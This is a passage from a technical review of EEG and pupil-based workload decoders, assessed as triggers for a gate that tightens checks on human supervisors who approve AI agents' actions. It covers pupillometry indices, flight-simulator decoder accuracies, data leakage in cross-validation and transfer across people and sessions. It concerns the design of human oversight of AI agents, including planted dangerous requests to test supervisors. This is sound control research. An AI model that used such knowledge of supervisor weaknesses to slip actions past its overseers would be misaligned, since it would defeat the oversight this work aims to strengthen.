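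Recordings from animals make it doubtful that a gate could use pupil size to identify which of these modes a supervisor is in, and so distinguish concentration from drifting attention. *Pupil diameter is not an accurate real-time readout of locus coeruleus activity* (Megemont, McBurney-Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that mice's pupils widened more as locus coeruleus cells fired more, but that pupil size predicted only a small part of the cells' activity from moment to moment. *Limitations of pupil diameter as a proxy for modes of locus coeruleus* (Thompson, Joshi and Gold, 2026) reports that in monkeys, the relationship between baseline and response in the pupil did not predict the same relationship in the cells. Pupil size can still track effort even if it is not a reliable gauge of locus coeruleus activity.

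Because pupils differ in size and wander over time, researchers usually measure change from a baseline, the average size just before the event of interest. *PupEyes*, a software library for eye data, offers two versions:

subtractive: corrected size = pupil size − baseline

divisive: corrected size = pupil size / baseline

If a supervisor's pupil averages 3.0 millimetres before a request appears and 3.2 while they read it, the corrected size is 0.2 millimetres by subtraction or a ratio of 1.07 by division. If the supervisor blinks during the baseline and the camera records a half-closed eye as 1.5 millimetres, the same 3.2-millimetre reading gives 1.7 millimetres or a ratio of 2.13. Mathôt, Fabius and colleagues (2018) warn about this kind of error in *Safe and sensible preprocessing and baseline correction of pupil-size data*. PupEyes subtracts the baseline by default because division is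 more likely to produce extreme values.

Baseline correction suits laboratory trials, which have a quiet interval before each stimulus. *Methods in cognitive pupillometry* (Mathôt and Vilotijević, 2022) is a guide written mainly for such experiments. A supervisor with eleven requests waiting has no quiet interval. Their pupils may already be wide when the next request opens, so the measured change from baseline would be small even if they were working hard.

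### Indices built on fast fluctuations

To avoid needing a baseline and to reduce the influence of light, several indices measure how the pupil's size fluctuates rather than how wide it is. The pupil constantly makes small movements, even in steady light. As *The Frequency of Rapid Pupil Dilations as a Measure of Linguistic Processing* explains, mental activity produces small, rapid dilations, whereas changes in lighting produce larger and slower ones.

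The Index of Cognitive Activity separates the two with a wavelet analysis, which splits a signal into slow and fast components and tracks when each occurs. It discards the large, slow swings and counts the small, rapid dilations that stand out from the noise. Its exact algorithm is unpublished, so outsiders can't verify it. The Index of Pupillary Activity is an open imitation. It removes the signal within 200 milliseconds of each blink, applies a wavelet analysis, and counts the sharp changes that remain.

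In *The Low/High Index of Pupillary Activity*, Duchowski, Krejtz and colleagues replaced the single fast band with a ratio of slow to fast fluctuations. Effort increases the fast fluctuations, so this index falls as load rises, whereas the earlier two rise. In a test on 13 people, the index averaged 3.45 when they counted backwards in steps of 17, 3.71 when they counted forwards in steps of 2, and 3.85 when they did no mental task. Only the difference between counting backwards and no task was statistically significant. In a second experiment, with a memory task, the new index separated two levels of difficulty that the older open index did not.

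*Measuring Mental Effort in Real Time Using Pupillometry* (Jayawardena, Jayawardana and Gwizdka, 2025) reports that all three indices come from offline analysis. An earlier real-time version, RIPA, gives a value between 0 and 1, and *Advanced Gaze Analytics Dashboard* (2024) treats values above 0.5 as higher load. But Jayawardena and colleagues found that, at the sampling rate used in RIPA's original test, its two filters had cut-offs of 82.5 and 340.5 hertz. Pupil changes related to thinking occur below about 4 hertz, so the filters were separating frequencies that carry mostly noise.

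Their replacement, RIPA2, sets the cut-offs at about 4 and 0.29 hertz. Each filter estimates how fast the pupil is changing, and the index is

RIPA2(*t*) = *L*(*t*)² − *V*(*t*)²,

where *L* is the rate of change with fluctuations up to 4 hertz left in and *V* is the rate with only the very slow ones. If *L* is 0.5 millimetres per second and *V* is 0.2, the index is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. Squaring removes the sign, so a rapidly narrowing pupil raises the index as much as a rapidly widening one. In tests, the index rose with the difficulty of a memory task and was higher when people made decisions than when they checked facts.

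RIPA2 produces a new value with every camera sample once it has about 3.2 seconds of signal, the length of its slower filter (973 samples at 300 per second). The filter's output corresponds to the middle of that span, so each value is about 1.6 seconds old. The documentation of *pupil lfhf*, an open-source program on GitHub that computes the slow-to-fast ratio, gives minimum durations of 10 seconds with a Fourier transform, 7.5 with wavelets and 1 with a simpler filter, citing a 2026 paper by Duchowski.

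| Method | Output | As load rises | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG classifier of Aricò and colleagues | Weighted sum, compared with a personal threshold | Rises | New value up to 8 times a second, averaged over 30 s |
| Task-evoked pupil response | Change from baseline, in millimetres or as a ratio | Rises | Begins in 0.1–0.2 s, but needs a clear event and a quiet baseline |
| Index of Cognitive Activity, Index of Pupillary Activity | Frequency of abrupt small changes | Rises | Offline |
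| Low/High Index of Pupillary Activity | Count based on the ratio of slow to fast fluctuations | Falls | Offline in its original form |
| RIPA2 | Difference between fast and slow rates of change, squared | Rises | Continuous, about 1.6 s late |

On speed alone, the pupil has the advantage, because RIPA2 could respond within a single approval decision and the EEG index often could not.

### What the labels teach the decoder

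A classifier learns whatever distinguishes the examples labelled "low" from those labelled "high". In the Toulouse experiment, every clean window from the hard run was labelled high, whether the student was struggling or coping. None of the labels recorded whether the student had made a mistake. The classifier therefore learned to recognise the brain signals that accompany heavy traffic, along with anything else that differed between the two runs, such as traces of extra talking and eye movement that the cleaning had missed.

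Self-ratings are the usual alternative. In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, their own performance and frustration. The traditional version weights the six ratings before combining them, and the "raw" version averages them. Ratings of 85, 5, 75, 70, 25 and 40 give a raw score of 50, as do six ratings of 50, so the score doesn't show what kind of load the person felt.

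The questionnaire is also too slow to label individual moments. Asking during a task interrupts it, so researchers usually ask afterwards and rely on participants' memory. Aricò and colleagues collected one rating for each 15-minute scenario, which covered an easy part, a hard part and the transition between them. A rating also can't show whether someone's judgement was sound, because a supervisor who approved everything without reading it could truthfully report a low workload.

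Difficulty, self-ratings and physiology can also diverge in the cases where a gate needs them to agree. Bend and colleagues describe an experiment in which ratings rose steadily with difficulty and performance fell steadily, while pupil dilation first grew and then shrank, probably because people stopped trying. Fehringer (2021), in *Optimizing the usage of pupillary based indicators for cognitive workload*, cites a listening experiment in which participants with lower ability more often gave up on the least intelligible speech, and their pupils dilated less for it than for speech of medium difficulty. If a gate treated a shrinking response as lower workload, it would relax its checks on a supervisor who had given up.

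Fehringer's own experiment instead found little change in the Index of Cognitive Activity as the task got harder. He gave 55 students spatial puzzles at six levels of difficulty, and accuracy dropped from 95% on the easiest to 43% on the hardest. The average index was higher on the easiest puzzles than when the students just looked at crosses beforehand, but it did not rise reliably from one level to the next.

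Recording both EEG and eye data might help to separate such states. Rivas-Vidal, Calvo Cordoba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 47 studies that did so in *Combining EEG and eye-tracking for cognitive and physiological states monitoring*. They found that workload, fatigue and stress left overlapping traces, which were easier to tell apart when the two signals were combined. However, a second signal doesn't change the training labels, so a classifier trained on the same easy and hard runs would still learn to recognise task difficulty, only more accurately.

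For an approval gate, the useful label would be whether the supervisor would have caught a bad request at that moment. Researchers could obtain it by planting dangerous requests and recording which ones people reject, as Anthropic did once per tester, but this would produce far fewer labels than calibration does. Two three-minute calibration runs give about 2,850 labelled windows, although they overlap so heavily that only 180 are separate. If a supervisor answers 200 requests a day and one in 50 is planted, a day gives four labels. Some of those would also be misleading as training data for the decoder, because an alert supervisor can still miss a planted request through lack of knowledge.

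## How accurately has workload been read in flight simulators?

Published accuracies for reading workload in flight simulators and similar laboratory tasks range from chance to 96%. Much of that spread comes from how researchers tested their decoders, and the highest figures tend to come from the weakest tests. None of the figures measures whether the person would have caught a mistake.

### Fourteen pilots and eight kinds of measurement

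The broadest recent comparison of signals, *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit* (Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues, 2026), comes from the German Aerospace Center. The team recorded eight kinds of measurement at once from airline pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. They excluded two of the 16 pilots they recruited, who arrived too sleepy. The other 14, all men, had 950 to 17,500 hours of flying experience.

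The pilots flew a simplified cruise for about an hour, in eight blocks of five minutes, two at each of four difficulty levels. Every 22 seconds or so they heard a new heading. At the easiest level they dialled in the heading they had just heard. At the harder levels they dialled in the heading from one, two or three commands earlier, so they had to remember several numbers while new ones arrived. They also had to correct the altitude whenever it drifted more than 40 feet from 20,000 feet.

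The pilots' own ratings separated all four levels. Their accuracy at entering headings fell significantly only at the hardest level, where it was 27 percentage points lower than at the easiest. The physiological measures varied widely in what they could separate:

| Measure | Levels it separated |
|---|---|
| EEG theta, middle of the forehead region (electrode Fz) | Levels two or three steps apart |
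| EEG theta, left front (F3) | Only the easiest from the hardest |
| EEG alpha, parietal | None |
| Blood oxygen in the left frontal brain, measured with light through the scalp | All except the two easiest from each other |
| Heart rate | The two easier levels from the two harder ones |
| Skin conductance | Only the easiest from the hardest |
| Breathing rate | Only the second level from the hardest |
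| Blood pressure, skin temperature | None |
| Gaze patterns | None |

Theta at Fz had a partial eta squared of .52, meaning that difficulty accounted for about half of the variation in theta left after setting aside stable differences between pilots. That is a large effect by the usual standards, but theta power was only about 20% higher at the hardest level than at the easiest. Each step in difficulty added 5 to 7%, too little to separate neighbouring levels. A larger sample might have made those steps statistically significant, but a gate has to act on one person's reading, which would be just as noisy.

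The lack of any effect in parietal alpha is a problem for decoders that depend on it, such as the one Aricò and colleagues built for air traffic controllers. Hamann and colleagues suspect that constant switching between the heading and altitude tasks masked the effect, and they therefore doubt that alpha is much use in a cockpit. A supervisor of five agents would also switch tasks constantly, which could mask the effect in the same way.

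The eye-tracking analysis covered only where the pilots looked and how often their gaze moved between instruments, so its result is not evidence about pupil measures. The displays were the same at every level of difficulty, so the pilots had little reason to look elsewhere as the memory task got harder.

The experiment also provides little evidence about overload. Although the pilots rated the hardest level at nearly 4 on a five-point scale, Hamann and colleagues conclude from the ratings and performance that the load was only medium. They expect their measures to respond more strongly at higher loads. That is plausible for heart rate, but pupil responses in other experiments shrank when people gave up, so some signals may not keep rising.

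### Decoders based on EEG

Hamann and colleagues compared averages and did not train a decoder. Verkennis, van Weelden and colleagues (2024) trained one in *Predicting Workload in Virtual Flight Simulations using EEG Spectral and Connectivity Features*. They used recordings from 49 people without flying experience, each of whom flew once in virtual reality and once on an ordinary screen. (The abstract gives 52 people, but the analysis used 98 recordings, two per person from 49 people.) The decoder classified each recording as having a high or low workload rating. The two classes were the same size, so guessing would score 50%.

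The decoder scored exactly 50% using only the power of the frequency bands, and 78% with measures of connectivity added. Connectivity here means how consistently the rhythms at the front and back of the head stay in step, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfectly locked). Including it is reasonable because holding and using information involves both regions.

The 78% is probably too high, though. Verkennis and colleagues tried every combination of the six NASA-TLX scales and built the workload ratings from the four that gave the best accuracy, which tailors the labels to the decoder. They also did not keep each person's two recordings together when dividing the data, so the decoder could be tested on someone whose other recording was in its training data. Band power may still be useful despite the 50% result, since they cite an earlier decoder from the same group that reached 80% with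 military pilots using band power alone.

*Cognitive load recognition in simulated flight missions* (2025) reports an experiment in which 36 students did the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), a set of computer tasks modelled on flying. They watched gauges, kept a target centred with a joystick and balanced fuel between tanks. Each student completed three sessions, and each session had one run of five and a half minutes at each difficulty level (low, medium and high). Guessing the level would be right 33% of the time.

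When the decoders were trained and tested on parts of the same session, the best one, a small neural network, scored 83%, 81% and 77% in the three sessions. A conventional classifier using band power scored 55%, 51% and 49%. When the decoders were trained on the first two sessions and tested on the third, all of them, including the neural network, scored between 33% and 37%, which is hardly better than guessing, even though the people and the task were the same.

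Fatigue cannot explain most of this drop, because the neural network still scored 77% when it was trained and tested within the third session. In the same experiment, the students also looked at a still image for five minutes before the tasks and again afterwards, and the neural network told the two recordings apart with 91% accuracy. Fatigue, the article's explanation, is likely to be part of the reason. But the result also means that EEG recorded at two different times can be very easy to tell apart even when the person is doing the same thing.

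### Decoders based on the eyes

Some "eye-tracking" decoders don't use pupil size, even though eye trackers can record it. Pogliano, Colavincenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Operator Workload from Oculometric Data in High-Demand Environments*, recorded pupil size in 28 volunteers, but their final model relied on blinks, fixations and rapid eye movements. The volunteers rested, then did five MATB trials and rated each one. The model sorted the recordings into rest, low, moderate and high workload with 77% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing among four equally common classes.

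This experiment had a stricter split than most, because each person's data went entirely into training or entirely into testing. However, the test set was small, with six recordings from each of five or six people (a fifth of the 28). The model found every low-workload trial but missed 44% of the high-workload trials, which an overload gate is meant to catch. The trials always went from easy to hard, so workload rose with time spent staring at a screen. Pogliano and colleagues also scaled each person's measurements using that person's lowest and highest values from the session, which a live system would not have until the session ended.

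The researchers then tried a live version on five of the same participants. It indicated high workload during the periods that the participants later described as demanding, though with some delay. The researchers gave no accuracy figure for this trial.

*Multimodal Assessment of Pilot Cognitive Workload Using ECG and Eye-Tracking Features* (Guan, Han and colleagues at Beihang University, 2026) did use pupil size. Thirty trainee pilots flew a simulated Su-27 fighter at three levels of difficulty. Eye data alone, with pupil diameter as one of five features, gave 71% accuracy. Heart data alone gave 89%, and the two combined gave 96%, the highest figure in this group of experiments. But Guan and colleagues do not describe how they divided the data between training and testing. The hardest flight also took place in cloud and the easier two in clear daylight, so screen brightness could have changed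 pupil size regardless of effort.

*Predicting Pilot Workloads Using Physiological Measures* (Carlsen, Manzi and colleagues, 2025), which analysed data from seven pilots in an F-35 simulator, has a similar problem. Models fitted to individual pilots distinguished an easy flight from a hard one with 91% accuracy, compared with 76% for models fitted to the whole group and 51% for a baseline that did not use the data. For some pilots, the change in pupil size was the most useful feature. But everyone flew the easy scenario first, and only the hard one required flying by instruments in poor visibility. Carlsen and colleagues warn that the model may have used pupil size to detect that a pilot was looking down.

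*Beyond performance* (Darvishi-Bayazi, Law and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-designed pupil experiment in a flight simulator, although it did not train a decoder. Twenty-four novices flew 90-second manoeuvres at three levels of difficulty: a single turn or climb, a turn or climb with a reversal, and combined changes in heading and altitude. Each person flew five manoeuvres at each difficulty, with 30 seconds of level flight beforehand. The difficulties came in a mixed order and the display stayed the same, so neither the passage of time nor the lighting can easily explain a difference between them.

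Pupils were larger during the hardest manoeuvres than during the two easier kinds, which did not differ from each other. Frontal theta followed the same pattern. Although average theta rose from the middle to the hardest level, it fell in 6 of the 24 participants, while heart rate rose in all 24. Some pupil recordings were missing because the tracker lost the eyes. The hardest manoeuvres also needed more movement of the controls, so the pupil changes may partly reflect physical activity.

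Other research links pupil size to workload, but not consistently. In *A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload*, 79% of the studies of pupil diameter reported significant differences between workload levels. *A Review of the Use of Gaze and Pupil Metrics* describes a simulated flying task in which the pupil was widest at medium difficulty and slightly smaller at high difficulty.

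How well pupil size measures workload also depends on the task. *REVELIO* (2025) compared signals by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect decoder. On memory tasks and computer games, pupil size scored 0.10 to 0.30 higher than heart signals. In driving, it scored 0.07 lower than heart signals and 0.16 lower than eye movements. Reading approval requests on an evenly lit screen may be more like the memory tasks than like driving, which would favour pupil size, but none of these experiments tested that.

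| Decoder | People | Signals | Levels (chance) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verkennis and colleagues | 49 | EEG | 2 (50%) | 78% |
| Carlsen and colleagues | 7 | Pupil, heart, brain oxygen | 2 (50%) | 91% individual models, 76% group models |
| *Cognitive load recognition in simulated flight missions* | 36 | EEG | 3 (33%) | 77–83% within a session, 33–37% on a later one |
| Guan and colleagues | 30 | Eyes including pupil, heart | 3 (33%) | 71% eyes, 96% combined |
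| Pogliano and colleagues | 28 | Gaze and blinks | 4 (25%) | 77% |

### How a decoder can score well without reading workload

EEG changes slowly for reasons unrelated to the task. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) lists slow drifts in the signal, changes in the contact between electrode and skin, and shifts in the background state of the brain. Two windows recorded ten seconds apart therefore resemble each other more than two recorded half an hour apart, whatever the person is doing.

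Aricò and colleagues used overlapping windows, but random splits can mislead even when the windows share no signal. In the MATB experiment, each difficulty level in a session was one unbroken run, divided into 165 non-overlapping two-second windows. With a random ten-part split, about 99% of the test windows have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data, with the same label. The decoder can then label windows correctly just by recognising which run they came from. Engineers call this leakage, because the training data contains information about the test data.

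White and Power (2023) demonstrated the effect in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, using EEG from 15 people who had watched film clips of three to four minutes, chosen to be positive, neutral or negative. They swapped the labels on half of the clips, so that the labels no longer matched the emotions but all windows from the same clip still shared a label. When windows were assigned to folds at random, the decoder classified clips as negative or neutral with 92% accuracy using the swapped labels, compared with 91% using the correct ones.

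In *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025) measured how the choice of cross-validation method affects workload decoding. They combined three EEG datasets from 74 people doing memory tasks at different difficulty levels, divided the recordings into separate two-second windows, and tested the same decoders on the same data in four ways. The table gives the average results for telling two difficulty levels apart, for the simplest of their four classifiers and the one that adapts most closely to its training data.

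| How they divided the data | Simplest classifier | Most adaptable classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the first block, test on later blocks | 59.4% | 65.9% |
| Hold out one whole block at a time | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| Hold out a tenth of the data at a time, in order | 65.0% | 81.8% |
| Hold out a random tenth at a time | 66.0% | 85.2% |

The same recordings can therefore give an accuracy of 66% or 85%, depending on the method. The method that gives 66% leaves the decoder less training data, but this accounts for little of the gap, because doubling the training data from one block to two added only 2 to 4 points. The adaptable classifier's score rose by 12 points when windows from the same block could appear in both the training and test data.

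Leakage can also lead researchers to choose the wrong decoder. The adaptable classifier was clearly the best of the four in the two lenient tests, but in the strictest test it did worse than a simpler one when the levels were close in difficulty. Leakage might explain why, in the Beihang results, a simple linear model scored 41% on heart data alone while a random forest, which is more flexible, scored 89%. Workload may affect the heart in a way that a linear model can't capture, but a forest that had learned features specific to each recording would produce the same gap.

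The problem was hard to avoid with the individual models in the F-35 experiment, because each pilot flew only one easy and one hard scenario. That left no second recording of either on which to test the pilot's model.

Holding out whole trials for testing can also bias the accuracy estimate. White and Power ran a second experiment with 12 people who read, listened or rested, in trials of 5, 15 or 60 seconds. The 5-second trials ran in random order and supplied one window each, so they gave a fair estimate of how separable the states were. For the harder comparison with 60-second trials, random splits usually overstated accuracy, by 8 to 12 points where the difference was significant. Holding out whole trials often understated it, by 6 to 11 points. They still think holding out whole trials better represents what a live system can achieve, because a live system always works on data recorded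 after its training data.

Leakage is sometimes small. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) tested 10 models on 23 tasks using recordings of blood oxygen in the brain. Holding out whole blocks lowered average accuracy only from 59.9% to 58.6%, and four tasks accounted for most of the drop. Readers therefore can't correct a published figure by subtracting a standard amount. They need to know how the researchers split the data, but Schroeder and colleagues cite a review in which only a quarter of studies gave the details.

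### Chance, small samples and long averages

An accuracy of 70% means more with four levels than with two. One way to compare them is to ask how much of the distance between guessing and perfection a decoder has covered:

score above chance = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Accuracy can be corrected for chance by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. With two equally common workload levels, 70% accuracy gives (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40. With four, it gives (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. This score is misleading when the levels are not equally common. If a person is overloaded 10% of the time, a decoder that always answers "low" is right 90% of the time.

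Guessing also produces a wider range of scores when the test is small. Someone who guesses between two workload levels 20 times will get at least 14 right, or 70%, in about one of every 17 such tests. For us to be reasonably confident that a decoder is doing better than guessing, it would have to score at least 75% on 20 test items but only 59% on 100. Windows cut from one recording provide less evidence than the same number of independent items, because a decoder tends to be right or wrong on neighbouring windows together. Schroeder and colleagues raised their chance levels to allow for sample size, and in their strictest test the decoders often failed to exceed those levels.

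Several of the clearest results also depend on averages taken over periods too long for a gate to use. Hamann and colleagues averaged each measure over five-minute blocks and then over both blocks at the same level, so each reading covers about ten minutes. Verkennis and colleagues computed every feature over a whole 300-second flight. Pogliano and colleagues trained on whole trials, and Guan and colleagues used one-minute windows. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a typical decision took between 16 and 39 seconds, so a decoder that needed five minutes of data would mostly measure workload during requests the supervisor had already answered.

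### A fair range

The most defensible accuracy figure for distinguishing two widely different levels of workload is 60 to 70% for a single two-second window, using a decoder calibrated on the same person. Schroeder and colleagues obtained this result when they kept blocks separate. Their participants did memory tasks at a desk, and a simulator adds movement, speech and changing scenery, so there is little reason to expect better accuracy in simulated flight.

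Averaging over a longer period should improve accuracy. If each window is right 66% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote over 15 windows, or 30 seconds, would be right about 90% of the time. But the errors are not independent, because drift that causes an error in one window will also cause one in the next. The true figure lies between 66% and 90%, and 70 to 80% is a reasonable working estimate for a 30-second reading. A claim above 90% needs evidence that the test data came from a separate recording.

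For three or more workload levels, a fair range for EEG accuracy starts at chance. The band-power classifier in the MATB experiment scored about 50% on three levels even with a lenient split, so its true accuracy is probably between chance (33%) and 50%. The neural network scored 83% but fell to 36% on a later session, so the 83% should not count as a higher estimate. The four-level result from Turin is more encouraging because the model was tested on people it had not seen, but one of the levels was rest, and the result comes from about 30 test recordings and uses measurements from complete trials. A gate that tightened in several steps as workload rose would rely on distinctions that these decoders have not reliably made. All of these ranges also assume that the decoder is used in a simulator or laboratory on the kind of task it was trained on, and accuracy could be lower for new people,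 on new days or in real aircraft.

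## Does a workload decoder work for another person, another day or another task?

An office that installed a workload-triggered gate would probably start with a decoder trained on other people, in a laboratory, on a different task. Each of these differences can lower the decoder's accuracy. The usual remedy is to calibrate it to its user, which often helps, but calibration takes time and the benefit may not last.

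### Another person

*Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested decoders in real aircraft on pilots whose data had not been used in training. Thirty-five pilots flew a Cessna 172 with an instructor, wearing a chest strap that recorded heartbeats and a wristband that recorded skin conductance and temperature. The study did not record EEG or eye measures. The pilots rated their workload from 0 to 10 for the takeoff, a steep turn, a stall exercise and the landing.

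The decoders had to detect whether a pilot found a segment harder than expected, given that pilot's usual ratings and the segment's average rating. For example, workload ratings averaged 4.89 overall and 5.57 for landings, so a pilot whose ratings averaged 6 would be expected to rate a landing about 6.7. A rating of 8 would count as high and a rating of 6 as low, even though 6 is above the average for all pilots.

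| What the decoder had not seen | Best workload score |
|---|---|
| The pilot | 0.60 |
| Some of the data windows from a familiar pilot's flight | 0.79 |
| One whole flight segment from a familiar pilot | 0.39 |

The score is the macro F1, which penalises misses and false alarms in both classes. Guessing gives about 0.5. The 0.79 is probably too high because the windows overlapped by two thirds, so the training and test data shared much of the same signal. The 0.39 is worse than guessing, but those decoders had only three segments to learn from. Each pilot's ratings were also labelled relative to that pilot's average, so holding out a "high" segment left mostly "low" ones, which biased the decoder towards the wrong answer.

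The score for unfamiliar pilots is therefore the most reliable of the three. Xu and colleagues conclude that the error rates are too high to justify intervening during a flight, and suggest using the readings in debriefings instead. Even the score of 0.60 depended on scaling each pilot's signals with data from the whole session, which a live system would not have.

*One size does not fit all* (2025), from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, compared individual and group models based on pupil size and heart activity. Three people, including members of the research team, each spent 6.8 to 10.8 hours on the MATB's flying-like computer tasks at ten levels of demand. Models fitted to one person were about 14 percentage points more accurate than models fitted to all three at identifying the level of demand, and 13 points more accurate at predicting the person's own workload rating.

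This comparison does not show how a decoder would work for someone new, because the group model was trained on data from all three people. The researchers also split 12-second windows randomly between training and test sets, which can cause leakage. An individual model plausibly works better, but three people are too few to estimate by how much.

EEG decoders also have trouble with new people. In *Cognitive Load Estimation Using Brain Foundation Models and Interpretability for BCIs*, Shama, Emmanouilidou and Tashev (2026) took large neural networks that others had trained on varied EEG recordings and adapted them using people in a virtual-reality flight simulator. They then tested the networks on five other people. The best network's estimates correlated with the load score at about 0.29, so they accounted for less than a tenth of its variation. An older approach using band power did about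 as well, at 0.30.

Some results are better. *Neuro-Informed Joint Learning Enhances Cognitive Workload Decoding in Portable BCIs* (2025) reports 62.7% accuracy at sorting workload into three levels for drivers the decoder had not been trained on, using a consumer EEG headband in a driving simulator. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulator experiment in which a decoder reached 82.6% on pilots it had not been trained on. Some information about workload clearly carries over between people, but a buyer cannot assume that a decoder will work well for a particular employee.

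### Why the same score can mean different loads

People's brain rhythms differ even at rest, so a threshold fitted to a group can miss high workload in one person and falsely report it in another. In an invented example, a decoder divides theta by alpha and treats anything above 0.8 as overload. One supervisor has 4 units of theta and 10 of alpha at rest, a ratio of 0.4. Hard work changes these to 5 and 7, which raises the ratio to 0.71, still below the threshold. Another supervisor has 4 units of each at rest, a ratio of 1, so the decoder reports overload before they have opened a request.

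As people age, their pupils tend to get smaller and their alpha rhythm tends to slow. If someone's alpha peaks at 8 hertz, a decoder with fixed frequency bands will count part of it as theta. When hard work weakens that person's alpha, the decoder may register a drop in theta and give a lower workload estimate.

Expertise changes how much workload a task causes. A database engineer may check a deletion request with little effort, while an accountant struggles with it. *Measuring aviator workload using EEG* (Feltman, Vogl and colleagues, 2024) describes research on helicopter pilots landing after an engine failure, in which familiarity with that procedure mattered more than total flying hours. It also cites an EEG experiment in which people with greater working memory capacity had lower workload on the same tasks. A low workload score can therefore be correct for an expert, but it can also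 come from a novice who has not noticed the problem.

Self-ratings cannot fully correct for these differences. Feltman and colleagues warn that experts may understate their workload, especially if they fear the consequences of admitting that a task overloaded them. Employees might have the same worry if their employer could see the calibration results.

Their own solution was to adjust the task to the person. Eight US Army helicopter pilots first flew four simulated flights so that the researchers could find the conditions that overloaded each of them. On a second visit, each pilot flew an easy flight and a hard one based on those results. The differences in EEG and ratings were larger than in the team's earlier experiments, which had given everyone the same conditions. But even with the difficulty matched to the pilot, the engagement index, beta divided by alpha plus theta, fell under high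 workload, although the researchers had predicted a rise.

### Another day

*Retrospective on the First Passive Brain-Computer Interface Competition on Cross-Session Workload Estimation* (Roy, Hinss and colleagues, 2022) describes the results of a 2021 competition, organised by researchers in France, on how well workload decoders work across days. A passive brain-computer interface reads a person's state without asking them to control anything. Fifteen volunteers did the MATB at three levels of difficulty, in three sessions exactly a week apart. Competitors received labelled EEG from the first two sessions and had to identify the difficulty level in each two-second window from the third.

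The winning team got 54.3% right. Guessing would get 33% on average and could reach about 38% by luck. Three of the ten valid entries, all using deep neural networks, did no better than chance on the third session. They had done very well when their designers trained them on one of the first two sessions and tested them on the other. Roy and colleagues suspect that the networks were too large for the amount of training data.

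The winning method measured how strongly the signals at different electrodes rose and fell together, then compared these patterns using Riemannian geometry, a way of measuring the distance between them. It selected a different set of 18 to 32 of the 61 electrodes for each person. Averaging its output over 30 seconds would probably have improved the score, but averaging helps less when a change between days causes errors in the same direction across many windows.

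*Dataset Fragmentation, Cognitive Variability, and Reproducibility Challenges in EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces* gives several reasons for such changes. The electrodes may sit in slightly different places or make different contact with the skin, and the person may be more tired or have learned the task. In the experiment by Shama and colleagues, the average load score fell from 0.90 to 0.64 over five days of practice. They calculated this score from the flight's difficulty and the person's skill and performance, not from EEG. A decoder calibrated on a "hard" task on Monday might therefore have learned to recognise a level of effort that the same task no longer required on Friday.

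Researchers have had more data since the competition. Hinss, Jahanpour and colleagues (2023), in *Open multi-session and multi-task EEG cognitive Dataset*, released more than 100 hours of EEG from 29 people, who each did four tasks in three sessions. Accuracy may also have improved. Haseeb, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring pilots’ mental workload in real flight conditions using multinomial logistic regression*, cite a decoder for simulated flight that scored 83% across sessions, compared with 91% on other clips. The 83% is much higher than 54%, but the two decoders worked on different recordings, so the difference does not measure progress. *Cognitive load recognition in simulated flight missions*, published three years after the competition report, still reported accuracy close to chance on a later session.

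None of the competition entries used data from the third session to adapt the decoder. Research on recognising people by their EEG suggests that this could help a lot. *Interpretable Spectral Features for Cross-Session EEG Biometric Identification and Verification* reports that the best accuracy for identifying people on a new day was 47%, which rose to 99.9% after calibration on some of that day's recordings.

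Workload decoding may not benefit as much. A person's identity stays the same throughout a session, so anything distinctive about that day's recording, including how the electrodes sit, can help identify them. Workload changes during the session, and a decoder has to separate that change from everything else that drifts. The review of reproducibility problems says that researchers should not treat calibration as a "neutral remedy", and should report how much data and how many labels from the new session they used. These amounts affect how practical a decoder is, for example if it needs ten minutes of labelled data every morning.

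### From the simulator to the aircraft

EEG can distinguish flying from watching someone else fly in a real aircraft, despite vibration, muscle activity and electrical interference. Haseeb and colleagues reanalysed recordings from 22 pilots in a light aircraft, made with six dry electrodes. Each pilot first watched an instructor fly a circuit around the airfield, then flew it themselves. A decoder classified two-second windows of EEG as watching or flying with an average accuracy of 84.6%.

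That figure is as high as many from simulators, but it has similar weaknesses. The researchers fitted the decoder separately to each pilot and tested it by nine-fold cross-validation, which could also have caused leakage. The low-workload circuit always came first, and the pilots used the controls only in the second circuit, so the decoder could have detected the passage of time or movement rather than workload. The contrast between watching and flying is also a problem for an approval gate, because supervisors watch in both easy and difficult periods. A decoder that can tell watching from flying may be unable to tell when a supervisor is overloaded.

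The relationship between theta and workload can also reverse. Yuan and colleagues report that the original analysis of a real-flight experiment found stronger theta under low workload. Feltman and colleagues found stronger theta under high workload in a helicopter simulator, as most theories predict. A decoder trained on the simulator data could therefore have ranked the real flights in the wrong order of workload. The tasks also differed, so the aircraft may not be the cause of the reversal.

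None of these experiments trained a decoder in a simulator and then tested it in an aircraft. A related experiment suggests that a model can fail even when it is only moved to another laboratory. *Cross-Modal Prediction of fNIRS Haemodynamics From Infra-Slow EEG* (2026) used EEG to predict a blood-oxygen signal from the brain, not workload. The model worked on a different task in the same laboratory, but in another laboratory its predictions had a slight negative correlation with the real signal. The researchers tried several corrections, including matching the electrodes, filters and time windows, but none solved the problem.

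An office is quieter than a cockpit, so some sources of noise would be weaker. But a company would probably use cheaper equipment than a laboratory, and its staff would fit the headsets themselves. Good results from a simulator or an aircraft would not show that the decoder works under those conditions.

### From flying to approving an agent's actions

A decoder can learn to recognise the task instead of the workload. In the cross-session competition, participants at the easy level kept a target centred and watched gauges and warning lights. The medium level added fuel management, and the hard level added radio messages and a faster target. A decoder could therefore identify the hard level partly from brain activity related to listening. This would work on the MATB but not for a supervisor who reads requests in silence.

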